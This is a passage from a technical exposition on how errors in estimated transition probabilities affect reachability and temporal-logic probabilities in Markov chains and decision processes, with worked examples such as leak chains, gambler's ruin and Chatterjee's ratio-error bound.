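| Lowest over all policies | 0 | 0.01 |
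| Highest over all policies | 0.01 | 1 |

The leak changes both the lowest failure probability and the policy that achieves it. If the model omits a real leak, the policy it gives as safest waits forever and fails with probability 1 in the real system, when 0.01 was possible. If the model includes a leak that doesn't exist, its safest policy shuts the machine down and accepts an unnecessary 1 percent risk. The loss from using the wrong model is at most 2e, where e is the largest error in any policy's failure probability, but this bound doesn't help here because e is 1.

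The equations again show which values the failure probability can jump to. Without the leak, the lowest failure probability satisfies h = min{h, 0.01}. Every number from 0 to 0.01 solves this equation, and the correct answer is the smallest, 0. With the leak, the equation becomes h = min{(1 − ε)h + ε, 0.01}, and its only solution is 0.01. Grover and colleagues identify end components as the source of the extra solutions in the equation without the leak. A finite MDP has no end components outside the goal states and a set of safe final states exactly when every policy eventually reaches a state in one of these two sets.

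If the machine had a second way to wait, without a leak, the lowest failure probability would still be 0. The highest would be 1, because a policy can keep choosing the leaky action. A single spurious leak can therefore ruin an analysis that must hold for every policy, even if the safest policy can avoid it.

For a finite horizon, the choice depends on how long the machine must last. With ε = 10⁻⁶, waiting is the safer action for horizons of up to about 10,000 steps.

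### Regular and singular perturbations

A recurrent class is a closed set of states that can all reach each other. Every run of a finite chain eventually enters one and stays there. A perturbation is regular if it leaves the recurrent classes unchanged, and singular if it merges them, splits them or lets runs leave one. Letting a good machine break down directly adds a transition but is still regular, because retirement and failure remain the only recurrent classes. Letting a machine return from retirement is singular, because failure is then the only recurrent class.

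Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv, in *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*, treat an estimation error as a perturbation that shrinks as the number of observations grows. The effect of a regular perturbation disappears as it shrinks, but a singular perturbation can have a large effect at any size above 0. Their example, from Schweitzer, is a two-state chain that switches states with probability ε/2 at each step. For any positive ε up to 1, the chain reaches the other state with probability 1 and spends half its time in each state in the long run, wherever it starts. At ε = 0, it never leaves its starting state, so the probability of reaching the other state drops to 0. The matrix of long-run probabilities changes from one with two identical rows to the identity matrix, so its rank jumps from 1 to 2.

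*Aggregation-Disaggregation Algorithm for E2-Singularly Perturbed Limiting Average Markov Control Problems* (Abbad and Filar, 1991) studies how to choose a policy in such systems to get a high long-run average reward. The model consists of separate processes joined by rare transitions. Abbad and Filar say this structure arises in managing hydroelectric dams and in controlling computer systems modelled as networks of queues. A policy that is good for nearly all small perturbations solves what they call the limit control problem, which is "entirely different" from the unperturbed problem. It includes the slow movement between the processes, which the unperturbed model leaves out.

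### Fast and slow movement

In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) describe systems made up of groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between them. They model the short-run behavior of such a system with a set of independent subsystems, and its long-run behavior with one aggregate system that has a single variable for each group.

Take four states, 1 to 4, in two pairs. From states 1 and 4, the chain stays put or moves to the other state of the pair, each with probability 1/2. From states 2 and 3, it moves to the other state of the pair with probability 1/2, crosses between 2 and 3 with probability ε, and otherwise stays put. Starting in state 1 with ε = 0.001, we get:

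| Steps | In state 1 | In state 2 | In state 3 | In state 4 | Has ever been in 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.393 |
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.993 |

The first pair reaches an even balance within a few steps, but the two pairs take thousands of steps to balance with each other. During that time, the two states of each pair remain about equally likely, so we can replace each pair by a single state, which gives Schweitzer's two-state example. While the chain is in the first pair, it is in state 2 about half the time, so it leaves the pair with probability about ε/2 per step.

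If we set ε to 0, the model predicts 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 at every step shown, which is accurate at step 10 but badly wrong at step 10,000. *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (2020) states more generally that, for any required accuracy, the separated model is that accurate up to some time, provided that the connections between the groups are weak enough. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, relates the accuracy of the aggregate approximation to the largest coupling between groups and to properties of the groups.

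There can be more than two time scales. In Abbad and Filar's model, transitions with probabilities of order ε join some of the processes into groups, and transitions with probabilities of order ε² join the groups. With ε = 0.001, moving between processes within a group takes thousands of steps, and moving between groups takes millions.

### When failure becomes likely

Although the probability of eventual failure jumps at ε = 0, the time until failure changes smoothly as the leak shrinks. In the leak chain, the expected time to failure is 1/ε steps. The probability of failure reaches 5 percent after about 0.05/ε steps, 50 percent after about 0.69/ε and 95 percent after about 3/ε. Halving the leak doubles all these times, and they go to infinity as the leak goes to 0.

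Whether the jump matters in practice depends on how long the system will run. Suppose a controller takes ten steps per second and has a leak of 10⁻⁹ per step. Its expected time to failure is a little over three years, and its failure probability reaches 5 percent after about two months. Over a ten-minute taxi to the runway, the failure probability is 0.000006.

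## Expected time to absorption as the measure of sensitivity

A reachability probability jumps when a state that could not reach the goal set gains a path to it. If the estimated chain has no such new path, an exact formula gives the error in its reachability probabilities, however large the errors in the transition probabilities are.

### An exact formula for the error

Let h(s) and ĥ(s) be the probabilities of ever entering the goal set from s in the true and the estimated chain. Let E = P̂ − P be the matrix of transition errors, whose rows each sum to zero. Outside the goal set, each reachability probability is the average of the reachability probabilities one step later, so

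h(s) = Σ P(s, t) h(t)

ĥ(s) = Σ P̂(s, t) ĥ(t) = Σ P(s, t) ĥ(t) + Σ E(s, t) ĥ(t),

where t runs over all states. Subtracting the top line from the bottom one gives

ĥ(s) − h(s) = Σ P(s, t) (ĥ(t) − h(t)) + Σ E(s, t) ĥ(t).

In a goal state, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0. In a state that cannot reach the goal set, h is 0, and ĥ is also 0 if the estimated chain adds no route. That leaves only the transient states, whose transitions among themselves form the matrix Q. The equation becomes ĥ − h = Q(ĥ − h) + Eĥ, and solving it gives

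ĥ − h = N(Eĥ), with N = (I − Q)⁻¹.

Probabilists call N the fundamental matrix. It equals I + Q + Q² + …, where Qᵏ(s, t) is the probability that a run from s is in t after k steps, so N(s, t) is the expected number of visits to t. The sum of row s of N is the absorption time T(s), the expected number of steps before a run from s enters the goal set or a state that cannot reach it. *Analyzing the Fault-Containment Time of Self-Stabilizing Algorithms* (2014) uses this row sum to analyse how quickly distributed algorithms recover from a fault.

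The error is the sum, over all states t, of the expected number of visits to t times a local error, Σ E(t, u) ĥ(u). The local error measures how much the wrong row changes the average danger of the next state. Each row of E sums to zero, so adding a constant to ĥ would not change the local error, and only differences in ĥ between the possible next states affect it.

This is the unlimited-horizon version of the formula behind Jiang's bound, with visits to each state replacing the sum over time steps. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for the expected total cost of reaching a goal.

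We can try it on the machine that fails with probability 1/7. For the table, we assume a row error of 0.01 in every condition. Each error shifts probability only between transitions that already exist, in the direction that raises the failure probability. We also use h in place of ĥ, which is accurate when the errors are small.

| Condition | Expected visits from good | Largest difference in h between next states | Effect of the row error |
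|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8.57 | 0.286 | 0.0245 |
| Worn | 1.43 | 0.500 | 0.0071 |
| Critical | 0.29 | 0.714 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 10.29 | | 0.0337 |

Solving the equations again with all three errors gives a failure probability of 0.180, so the exact change is 0.037. Although a machine in good condition cannot fail in the next step, the error in the row for good condition has the largest effect because the machine spends so many steps in that condition.

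### Missed leaks and spurious leaks

The formula still holds when the estimated chain loses routes to the goal set. Suppose the model omits the leak in a leak chain. Then N is 1/ε, and the local error is −ε because the model moves probability ε from failure, where ĥ is 1, to the starting state, where ĥ is 0. The product of N and the local error is −1, which correctly equals the estimated probability of failure from the starting state, 0, minus the true probability, 1.

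If only the model has the leak, the formula does not apply, because the starting state cannot reach failure in the true chain. That state is therefore not transient and has no row in N.

Exchanging the two chains in the derivation gives a companion formula,

ĥ − h = N̂(Eh),

where N̂ is the fundamental matrix of the estimated chain. It requires that no state without a route to the goal set in the model has one in reality. This version covers the spurious leak and fails for the missed one. If the chains agree on which states can reach the goal set, both formulas hold.

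### The absorption-time bound

Since ĥ lies between 0 and 1, no local error can exceed ε in size. Adding these errors over all visits gives

|ĥ(s) − h(s)| ≤ εT(s).

The coupling argument gives the same bound, because it matters only whether the two runs part before absorption. The expected number of steps at which they could part is T(s), which replaces the horizon H. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) makes a similar replacement in bounding the probability that a controlled system meets a specification. Its bound uses the mean time to hit a set, which is finite only if runs hit the set with probability 1. For reachability, we therefore have to count a run as finished either when it reaches the goal set or when it can no longer do so.

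The bound gives 0.103 for the machine, nearly three times the actual change of 0.037. It could be exact only if every wrong row moved probability between a next state with ĥ = 0 and one with ĥ = 1. We can tighten it by measuring how much ĥ differs among the next states. In the discounted setting, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) bounds each one-step error by half the range of the value function times the sum of absolute differences between the rows. In our notation this is ε times the range, and for reachability we need only the range of ĥ over the next states.

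### The two-exit chain

In the two-exit chain, each exit has probability τ, so a run waits 1/(2τ) steps on average and ends in the goal with probability 1/2. Suppose the estimated chain moves probability ε from the goal exit to the other one, with ε at most τ. Its reachability probability is

(τ − ε)/(2τ) = 1/2 − ε/(2τ).

The error is exactly the absorption time multiplied by ε. With ε = 0.001, we get:

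| Exit probability τ | Absorption time | Estimated reachability probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 0.002 | 250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0 | 0.500 |

A row error of 0.001 is harmless in the top row but removes the goal exit in the bottom one. The answer is accurate only if ε is small compared with τ. For any fixed ε > 0, some chain of this kind has exits rare enough to make the error large.

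The bound is exact here because the error moves probability between the goal, where ĥ is 1, and a state where ĥ is 0. Other errors in the same row change the reachability probability less. If the extra probability for the goal exit comes from the self-loop, the error in the reachability probability is ε/(4τ + 2ε), about half as large. If the model halves both exit probabilities, the row error is τ and the bound is 1/2, but the reachability probability stays at 1/2 because runs take twice as long on average without changing how often they end in each state.

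In *Perturbation of CTMC Trapping Probabilities with Application to Model Repair*, Gouberman, Siegle and Tati (2017) study this kind of change in continuous time. They take a chain whose transient states can all reach one another and multiply every rate of moving to an absorbing state by the same small factor. As the factor goes to zero, the time to absorption grows without bound, but the probability of ending in each absorbing state converges to a limit that is the same from every transient state.

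### The gambler's-ruin chain

With n = 50, the states run from 0 to 100, and the goal is state 0. When moves up and down are equally likely, h(k) is the average of h at the two neighbouring states, so it falls in equal steps as k increases. This gives h(k) = 1 − k/100, which is 1/2 at state 50. The expected absorption time from state k is k(100 − k), which is 2,500 steps from state 50.

Now suppose the estimated chain moves down with probability 0.51 and up with probability 0.49 in every state between the ends. Its equation,

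ĥ(k) = 0.51ĥ(k − 1) + 0.49ĥ(k + 1),

implies that the drop in ĥ from each state to the next is ρ = 0.51/0.49 times the drop before it. Adding up the drops gives

ĥ(k) = (ρ¹⁰⁰ − ρᵏ)/(ρ¹⁰⁰ − 1).

For k = 50, this equals 1/(1 + ρ⁻⁵⁰), or 0.881, so a row error of 0.01 raises the probability of ending at 0 from 0.5 to 0.88.

The absorption-time bound is 0.01 × 2,500 = 25, which is vacuous. The exact formula requires the expected number of visits to each state. A run from 50 visits state k on average k times if k is at most 50, and 100 − k times otherwise. The local error in state k is 0.01 × [ĥ(k − 1) − ĥ(k + 1)]. If we use h in place of ĥ, the bracketed difference is 0.02 everywhere, so each visit contributes 0.0002 and the 2,500 expected visits contribute 0.5 in total.

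That is more than the actual change of 0.381. In the estimated chain, the difference is 0.0016 at state 1, 0.011 at state 50 and 0.078 at state 99. The differences are large near state 100, where runs seldom go, but only about half of 0.02 in the middle, where runs go often. Weighting the differences by the visits gives exactly 0.381.

For smaller errors, the estimate based on h is almost exact, while the bound remains 50 times too high:

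| Row error | Estimated probability of ending at 0 | Actual change | Estimate using h | Absorption-time bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.5 | 25 |

For general n, the expected absorption time from the middle state is n², and the values of h at a state's two neighbours differ by 1/n. The change in h at the middle state is therefore about εn, and the bound is εn².

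A row error of the same size changes the final probability far more if it connects states with very different values. Suppose the estimated chain jumps straight to 0 with probability 0.0001 from every state between the ends, and otherwise moves up or down with equal probability. The probability of ending at 0 from the middle is then 0.603, compared with 0.505 for a drift error of the same size. The chain takes about as long to reach an end in both cases, but a jump from the middle to 0 raises the value by 0.5, while a single step toward 0 raises it by 0.01.

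Errors can also cancel. Every row except that of state 50 is wrong if the estimated chain drifts towards 0 below state 50 and equally strongly towards 100 above it. But by symmetry, a run from 50 still ends at 0 with probability exactly 1/2.

The error in a reachability probability depends on how much time runs spend in states with incorrect transition probabilities, and on how much the reachability probabilities from the possible next states differ. A long expected time to absorption therefore does not by itself make a result sensitive.

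### Errors in rarely visited states

A bound that multiplies ε by a single number is the same whichever row contains the error. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (2014) criticizes such bounds for the invariant distribution, the long-run share of time a chain spends in each state. This distribution is often extremely sensitive to some transition probabilities and insensitive to others, and a bound with one condition number cannot reflect this difference.

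Solan and Vieille (2018), in *Perturbed Markov Chains*, illustrate this with three states. State 1 leads to state 3 with a small probability δ and otherwise to state 2, and states 2 and 3 both lead straight back to state 1. The perturbed chain sends a fraction η of the departures from state 3 to state 2 instead. With δ = η = 0.01, state 3's share of the time changes by only 0.005 percent of its value. An earlier bound by Cho and Meyer, which multiplies the error by a mean first-passage time (the expected time to get from one state to another), allows a change of 100 percent. The bound is loose because it counts the whole long passage to state 3, although the chain spends nearly all of that time in states whose transition probabilities are correct.

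Solan and Vieille also prove a reachability result about the state through which a run leaves a given set. The probabilities of the possible exits are nearly right if the ratio errors are small for all frequent transitions. A transition's frequency is relative to how often the chain leaves its most isolated set of states, so a rare transition still counts as frequent if it is the main way out of such a set. The result shows which errors matter, but its guarantee contains a constant of about 10¹¹ for a chain with ten states, so it is of little use for calculating a bound.

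### Policies that postpone absorption

The formula and the bound also apply to a Markov decision process under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. For a policy that uses the history, the coupling argument gives the same bound if we use the absorption time under that policy.

A bound that holds for all policies must use the longest absorption time among them, which can be infinite. In the earlier example, we can shut down a machine with a 1 percent risk of destroying it. If waiting is perfectly safe, a policy that waits k steps and then shuts the machine down has an absorption time of k + 1. We can make k as large as we like, so no finite absorption time covers every such policy. If the model wrongly gives each waiting step a 0.001 probability of failure, the estimated failure probability is 0.103 for k = 99 and 0.636 for k = 999, while the true one is always 0.01.

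The problem disappears if every policy eventually brings the run to the goal set or to a safe final state. The longest expected absorption time is then finite and solves

T(s) = 1 + max Σ P(s, a, t) T(t),

where the maximum is over the actions a. Multiplying this T by ε limits the error for every policy, and so for the highest and lowest failure probabilities too.

If some policies may never reach the goal, we can limit the comparison to those that do not take too long. Tarbouriech and colleagues do this when looking for the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest cost. When some steps have zero cost, the lowest-cost policy may never arrive, and estimation errors can accumulate indefinitely. They therefore consider only policies whose expected time to the goal is at most θ times the shortest possible, for a chosen θ. This makes the problem solvable, but the number of observations in their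 guarantee grows with the inverse cube of the required accuracy, instead of the inverse square when every step has a positive cost.

A similar limit makes sense for failure probabilities, since waiting does not directly add to the probability of failure. The resulting guarantee does not cover a controller that waits longer than the limit allows.

### Computing the absorption time from a learned model

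In practice we know only the estimated chain, so we can compute its absorption time T̂ but not the true T. We find T̂ by solving one more linear system, (I − Q̂)T̂ = 1, where Q̂ is the estimate of Q and 1 is a column of ones. A similar system with Q̂ transposed gives the expected visits from one starting state, so we don't need to compute the whole matrix N̂.

The alternative is a worst-case bound that depends on the transition probabilities only through p_min. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) show in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that if runs reach a target with probability 1 from every state, the expected time to reach it is at most D/p_minᴰ, where D is the length of the shortest path to the target from the state farthest from it. For the gambler's-ruin chain with both ends as the target, D is 50 and the bound is about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ steps, while the actual expected time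 is at most 2,500.

The companion formula ĥ − h = N̂(Eh) gives the simple bound |ĥ(s) − h(s)| ≤ εT̂(s) on the error in the reachability probability. We can compute this bound from the model and its error limit, without knowing the true absorption time. We need the true absorption time to know how long the real system will run, or to get a sharper bound that uses the differences in ĥ.

To bound the true time, we can follow the value of T̂ along a run of the true chain. In the estimated chain, T̂ falls by exactly 1 per step on average, because one step has passed. The true chain has a different average next value, but the difference is at most εT̂_max, where T̂_max is the largest absorption time from any state. So in the true chain T̂ falls by at least 1 − εT̂_max per step on average. If this number is positive, then because T̂ cannot go below zero,

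T(s) ≤ T̂(s)/(1 − εT̂_max).

If εT̂_max is 0.1, the true expected absorption time is at most 11 percent longer than the estimate, and if it is 0.5, at most twice as long. At 1 there is no bound, because the estimated chain might leave its starting state with probability ε per step while the true chain never leaves.

Other versions of this result have stricter conditions. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2017) shows that the largest mean first-passage time at most doubles if each transition probability is off by at most 1/(8DS²), where D is an upper bound on that time and S is the number of states. With ten states, the row error must be about 80 times smaller than in the argument above. With a cost of 1 per step, the lemma of Tarbouriech and colleagues bounds the true time by (1 + 4εT̂_max) times the estimated time. Its printed condition allows εT̂_max up to 1, but the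 proof only works up to 1/4.

The condition εT̂_max < 1 is sufficient but not necessary. Akshay and colleagues tested a similar condition on seven small systems. They computed the expected time to the target in a learned model, perturbed the transition probabilities to create a "true" system, and checked whether the computed time still fell on average at every step. It did in all seven, although their condition failed in three. In one system with 100 states, the error multiplied by the longest expected time was 107, above the limit of 1, yet the computed time fell by at least 0.958 per step on average. They explain that a single rare transition can make the longest expected time very large without affecting progress elsewhere.

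As with ĥ, using the differences in T̂ between possible next states gives a better bound. Suppose the learned model is the gambler's-ruin chain with equal chances, and the true probabilities of moving up and down may each be off by 0.001. Here εT̂_max is 2.5, so the simple argument fails. But the two neighbours of a state differ in T̂ by at most 196 steps, so T̂ falls on average by at least 1 − 0.196 = 0.804 per step in the true chain. The true expected absorption time from the middle is at most 2,500/0.804, about 3,110 steps. Each step adds at most 0.001 × 0.02 to the error in the reachability probability, so the total error is at most 0.062. The constant drift in the table above, with the same row error, changes the reachability probability by 0.050.

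All these calculations assume that any state the model treats as unable to reach the goal set is unable to reach it in reality. If the model omits a transition that makes the goal set reachable from such a state, this assumption is false, but the calculations do not reveal the error. For example, if the model never leaves its starting state, it cannot reach failure, so T̂ and the calculated error limit are both 0. Adding the suspected transition with a probability of 10⁻⁶ changes T̂ to a million steps. With ε = 0.001, the limit rises from 0 to 1,000, correctly showing that the model gives no guarantee about eventual failure.

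## Errors that leave the set of possible transitions unchanged

The designers of a system often know which transitions are possible, and need data only to find out how likely they are. Chatterjee considers this realistic for systems described by state variables, because it is usually clear which variables can change in a given step. If the estimated chain has the correct support, it has no missed or spurious transitions, which caused the jumps between 0 and 1. There is then a bound on the error that involves neither a horizon nor the absorption time. If two chains have the same support and the ratio error between them is r, the probability of any parity objective differs by at most

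(1 + r)^(2|S|) − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. With 50 states and every transition probability correct to within 0.1 percent, for example, the bound is 0.105, with no limit on how long the system runs.

A parity objective gives each state a whole number, its priority. A run meets the objective if the smallest priority it visits infinitely often is even. To express reachability, we make every goal state absorbing with priority 0 and give all other states priority 1. Parity objectives can express every property that a finite automaton can check on an infinite run, including every LTL property, though this sometimes requires extra states that record what has happened so far. Chatterjee's proof extends Solan's 2003 continuity theorem for discounted rewards.

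### An exit probability without subtraction

The formula h = (I − Q)⁻¹b makes it hard to see why ratio errors have a limited effect, because it contains a subtraction. For a state with a self-loop of probability 0.999, the subtraction gives 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, and raising the self-loop probability by only 0.05 percent halves this difference. A formula by Freidlin and Wentzell gives the same reachability probability using only multiplication, addition and one division.

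Let C be the set of transient states. For each state in C, choose one of its outgoing transitions. If the chosen transitions form a loop anywhere in C, discard the choice. Otherwise, following the chosen transitions from any state in C eventually leads out of C. The weight of a choice is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. The probability that a run from s leaves C by entering t is

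(total weight of the loop-free choices that lead from s to t) / (total weight of all loop-free choices).

(As Chatterjee prints the formula, the upper sum also admits choices with a loop elsewhere in C, which can make the result too large. This slip does not affect the proof, which uses only the general form of the two sums.)

Take a machine with just two working conditions, good and worn. In each step, a good machine becomes worn with probability 0.2, goes into safe retirement with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays good. A worn machine returns to good with probability 0.5, fails with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays worn. There are three loop-free choices:

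| Transition from good | Transition from worn | Weight | Good machine ends in | Worn machine ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to worn | to failure | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | failure | failure |
| to retirement | to failure | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | retirement | failure |
| to retirement | to good | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | retirement | retirement |

The weights add up to 0.08. A good machine therefore fails with probability 0.02/0.08 = 0.25, and a worn one with probability 0.03/0.08 = 0.375. Both numbers solve the usual equations for h.

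The formula omits the probabilities of staying good or staying worn because it excludes loops, including self-loops. Halving both exit probabilities of the two-exit chain therefore leaves its reachability probability at 1/2. Only the relative sizes of the exit probabilities matter, and small ratio errors approximately preserve them, however rare the exits are.

Suppose every transition probability may be wrong by a factor of up to 1 + r. Each weight in the table is a product of two probabilities, so it changes by a factor of at most (1 + r)². A sum of positive terms cannot change by a larger factor than its terms do, so the same limit holds for the upper and lower sums, and their ratio changes by a factor of at most (1 + r)⁴. With m transient states, each weight is a product of m probabilities, so the ratio changes by a factor of at most (1 + r)^(2m). The two reachability probabilities therefore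 differ by at most the smaller one times ((1 + r)^(2m) − 1). Replacing the smaller one by 1 and m by |S| gives the bound at the start of this section.

For r = 0.1, the worst errors for a good machine would multiply the probabilities of wearing out and failing by 1.1 and divide those of retirement and repair by 1.1. Its failure probability would rise from 0.25 to 0.320, which is below the bound of 0.25 × 1.1⁴ = 0.366.

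The same argument gives a sharper result when applied to the odds of failure, h/(1 − h). The sum in the denominator cancels, leaving the weight of the choices that lead to failure divided by the weight of those that lead to safety. The odds therefore also change by a factor of at most (1 + r)^(2m). In the example, they can rise from 1/3 to at most 0.488, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.328. The resulting bound on the failure probability never exceeds 1, although it may come very close for a large chain.

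### Parity objectives, policies and games

We can reduce a parity objective on a Markov chain to reachability, because whether a run meets the objective depends only on the smallest priority in the recurrent class it enters. Chains with the same support have the same recurrent classes, so the exit formula applies directly.

Chatterjee's proof is longer because his theorem also covers games in which two players choose their moves at the same time. Such a game may have no optimal strategy for a parity objective, and even a nearly optimal strategy may need unlimited memory, so he cannot simply fix the best strategies and study the resulting chain. With discounting, there are optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

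The proof gives each state s its own discount factor λ(s) below 1. In effect, a run stops on each visit to s with probability 1 − λ(s), and the discounted value is the probability that it stops in a state with even priority. Stopping in s is equivalent to moving to an absorbing copy of s, so this value is also an exit probability, with all |S| original states as the set C. The stopping probabilities are the same in both chains and add no error. The bound (1 + r)^(2|S|) − 1 therefore holds for all discount factors. The proof then takes the discount factors to 1 one after another, in an order that depends on the priorities. By an earlier theorem, the discounted value converges to the value of the parity objective, so the bound holds for that value too. A bound containing 1/(1 − γ), like the simulation lemma's, would grow to infinity as γ approaches 1.

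The bound B for Markov chains also applies to a pair of Markov decision processes. The best policy for one model under a parity objective needs neither memory nor randomness, so using it in both models gives two Markov chains with the same states. The policy's value in the other model is lower by at most B, and the best value there is at least that high. Exchanging the models gives the opposite inequality. The highest and lowest failure probabilities therefore each differ by at most B between the models.

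Policies that postpone absorption, such as waiting a long time before shutting a machine down, no longer cause a problem. If waiting is perfectly safe, it is also perfectly safe in an estimated model with the correct support.

### From absolute errors to ratio errors

Error limits for estimated probabilities are usually absolute. Let p_min be the smallest positive probability in the first chain. If no transition probability is off by more than d, and d is below p_min, the ratio error r is at most d/(p_min − d), as with row errors. Chatterjee uses this form in an appendix example, but the main text uses the simpler d/p_min, which can be too low if the second chain contains a smaller probability. For example, if p_min is 0.01, d is 0.005, and the second chain gives a transition 0.005 where the first gives it 0.01, then d/p_min is 0.5, but r is 1 because one probability is twice the other. The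 simpler form is correct if p_min is the smallest positive probability across both chains.

The difference is negligible when d is much smaller than p_min, and it does not invalidate the theorem on optimal policies. That theorem says that a best policy for one model, if it uses neither memory nor randomness, comes within a of the best possible value in the other, provided that

d ≤ (p_min/2) × ((1 + a/2)^(1/(2|S|)) − 1).

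The factor of 1/2 in front covers the correction, because d/(p_min − d) is at most 2d/p_min whenever d is at most p_min/2.

This condition is hard to meet. With ten states, p_min = 0.01 and a = 0.1, no transition probability may be off by more than 0.000012. Estimating a probability of 0.01 with a standard error that small would take about 66 million observations of the state.

### Comparison with the gambler's-ruin chain

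Chatterjee uses the gambler's-ruin chain to show that the bound grows at the right rate. As we saw, a small drift of ε towards 0 changes the probability of ending there by about nε. The ratio error is about 2ε and there are 2n + 1 states, so the bound is about 8nε, which is also linear in the number of states. If the chain instead moves up or down with probability τ each and otherwise stays put, the change is about nε/(2τ), so the division by p_min is necessary as well.

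For n = 50, we can compare the actual change with the bounds:

| Row error | Actual change | Absorption-time bound | Ratio bound | Limit from the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.050 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.098 |
| 0.01 | 0.381 | 25 | 58 | 0.482 |

For the two smaller errors, the ratio bound is much better than the absorption-time bound because it depends on the number of states (101) rather than the number of steps (2,500). For a row error of 0.01, the ratio bound is vacuous because it grows exponentially once r|S| exceeds about 1. The limit from the odds stays below 1/2, but it rules out little, since a change of 1/2 would make ruin certain.

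The theorem guarantees continuity for every finite chain, but the guarantee is numerically useful only if the ratio error is small compared with 1/|S|. Model checkers routinely handle models with millions of states, for which the transition probabilities would have to be correct to about one part in ten million. For most such models, the error in the reachability probability is probably far below the bound, since few are arranged so that every wrong transition pushes the result in the same direction, but the bound cannot be used to identify those models.

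### One temporal formula and all of them at once

An LTL formula describes a property of a single run, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". To calculate its probability, we can combine the chain with an automaton that reads the run and tracks what matters for the formula. If the automaton has k states, the combined chain has at most k|S| states and the same ratio error as the original chain. The formula's probability is therefore off by at most (1 + r)^(2k|S|) − 1, which goes to 0 as r goes to 0 for any fixed formula.

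But k depends on the formula, and longer formulas can need larger automata. For any ratio error above 0, the bound becomes vacuous once the automaton is large enough. No better proof could avoid this, because some pairs of chains with tiny ratio errors give opposite answers for a well-chosen formula.

Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Distances between Markov Chains*, demonstrate this with a coin that someone tosses forever. One coin is fair and the other lands on tails with probability 1/2 + ε. Consider the event that at most a fraction 1/2 + ε/2 of the first n tosses are tails, a threshold halfway between the two coins. For ε = 0.01, its probabilities are approximately:

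| Number of tosses n | Fair coin | Biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| 90,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

A smaller bias requires more tosses, in proportion to 1/ε², but the difference still approaches 1. Each of these events can be written as an LTL formula. For example, "at most six tails in ten tosses" is the same as "at least four heads", and the formula lists all 210 ways to place four heads among the ten tosses. The formulas soon become very long, but they are still valid.

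As a result, no learning method can guarantee from finitely many observations that all LTL formulas have nearly the right probability. Unless the estimated bias of the coin is exactly correct, some formula's probability will be far off. Daca and colleagues prove a related result about using tests to estimate the largest difference in probability between two unknown chains, over all events. For the two coins, this difference is 0 if the biases are equal and 1 otherwise. An algorithm that stops after finitely many tosses of a fair coin would behave almost the same way if the coin had a sufficiently small bias, so it would give the wrong answer for that coin. Knowing p_min does not help, but knowing that all true probabilities have at most, say, two decimal digits does, because rounding a good estimate then recovers them exactly.

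The event that the long-run share of tails is exactly 1/2 has probability 1 for the fair coin and 0 for any biased one. No LTL formula can express this event, because the probability of each formula changes continuously with the bias. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (2014) shows that some event always attains the largest difference in probability between two chains, but that in general no finite automaton can recognise it.

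We can get a single bound for all properties in a restricted family. Properties given by automata with at most k states share the bound with k|S| in the exponent. Formulas that say only which kinds of states occur infinitely often, or at every step from some point on, need no additional states, because the recurrent class that the run enters determines whether they hold. Daca and colleagues show that for both families, we can estimate the largest difference between two chains from observations, given a lower bound on p_min.

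In Markov decision processes, the ratio bound is weaker for policies with memory. Suppose a policy tosses one of the coins 40,000 times, then chooses a safe action if at most 50.5 percent of the tosses were tails and a fatal one otherwise. Its failure probability is 0.023 with the fair coin and 0.977 with the biased one, although the ratio error is only about 0.02. The highest and lowest failure probabilities over all policies are 1 and 0 with either coin, as the theorem requires. The theorem limits the error for these extremes and for every policy without memory. A policy with memory acts like an automaton, so the number of its memory states multiplies |S| in the exponent.

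### Probability thresholds inside a formula

A formula in the logic PCTL can contain a statement about a probability, such as "the probability of eventual failure is at least 1/2", which is either true or false in each state. In the waiting state of the two-exit chain, this probability is exactly 1/2, so the statement is true. If the failure exit has probability τ − 10⁻¹² instead of τ, the probability of eventual failure is below 1/2 and the statement is false.

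This statement can be used inside other statements. Suppose a state is called risky if the probability of failure from it is at least 1/2, and a new starting state always moves to the waiting state. The probability that the next state is risky is then 1 in the original chain and 0 in the perturbed one. The chains have the same support and their failure probabilities differ only slightly, but the threshold turns that small difference into the largest possible one. Unlike the formulas that distinguish the two coins, this formula is short and stays the same however small the error is.

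The jump can occur only if a probability lies exactly on a threshold. In practice, we compare the distance from the threshold with the error bound. If the estimated failure probability in a state is 0.53 and the bound is 0.01, the state is risky in the true system as well. If the estimate is 0.505, we do not know whether the state is risky, so every statement that relies on its being risky is uncertain too. The same applies to the final verdict when a safety requirement sets a maximum failure probability.

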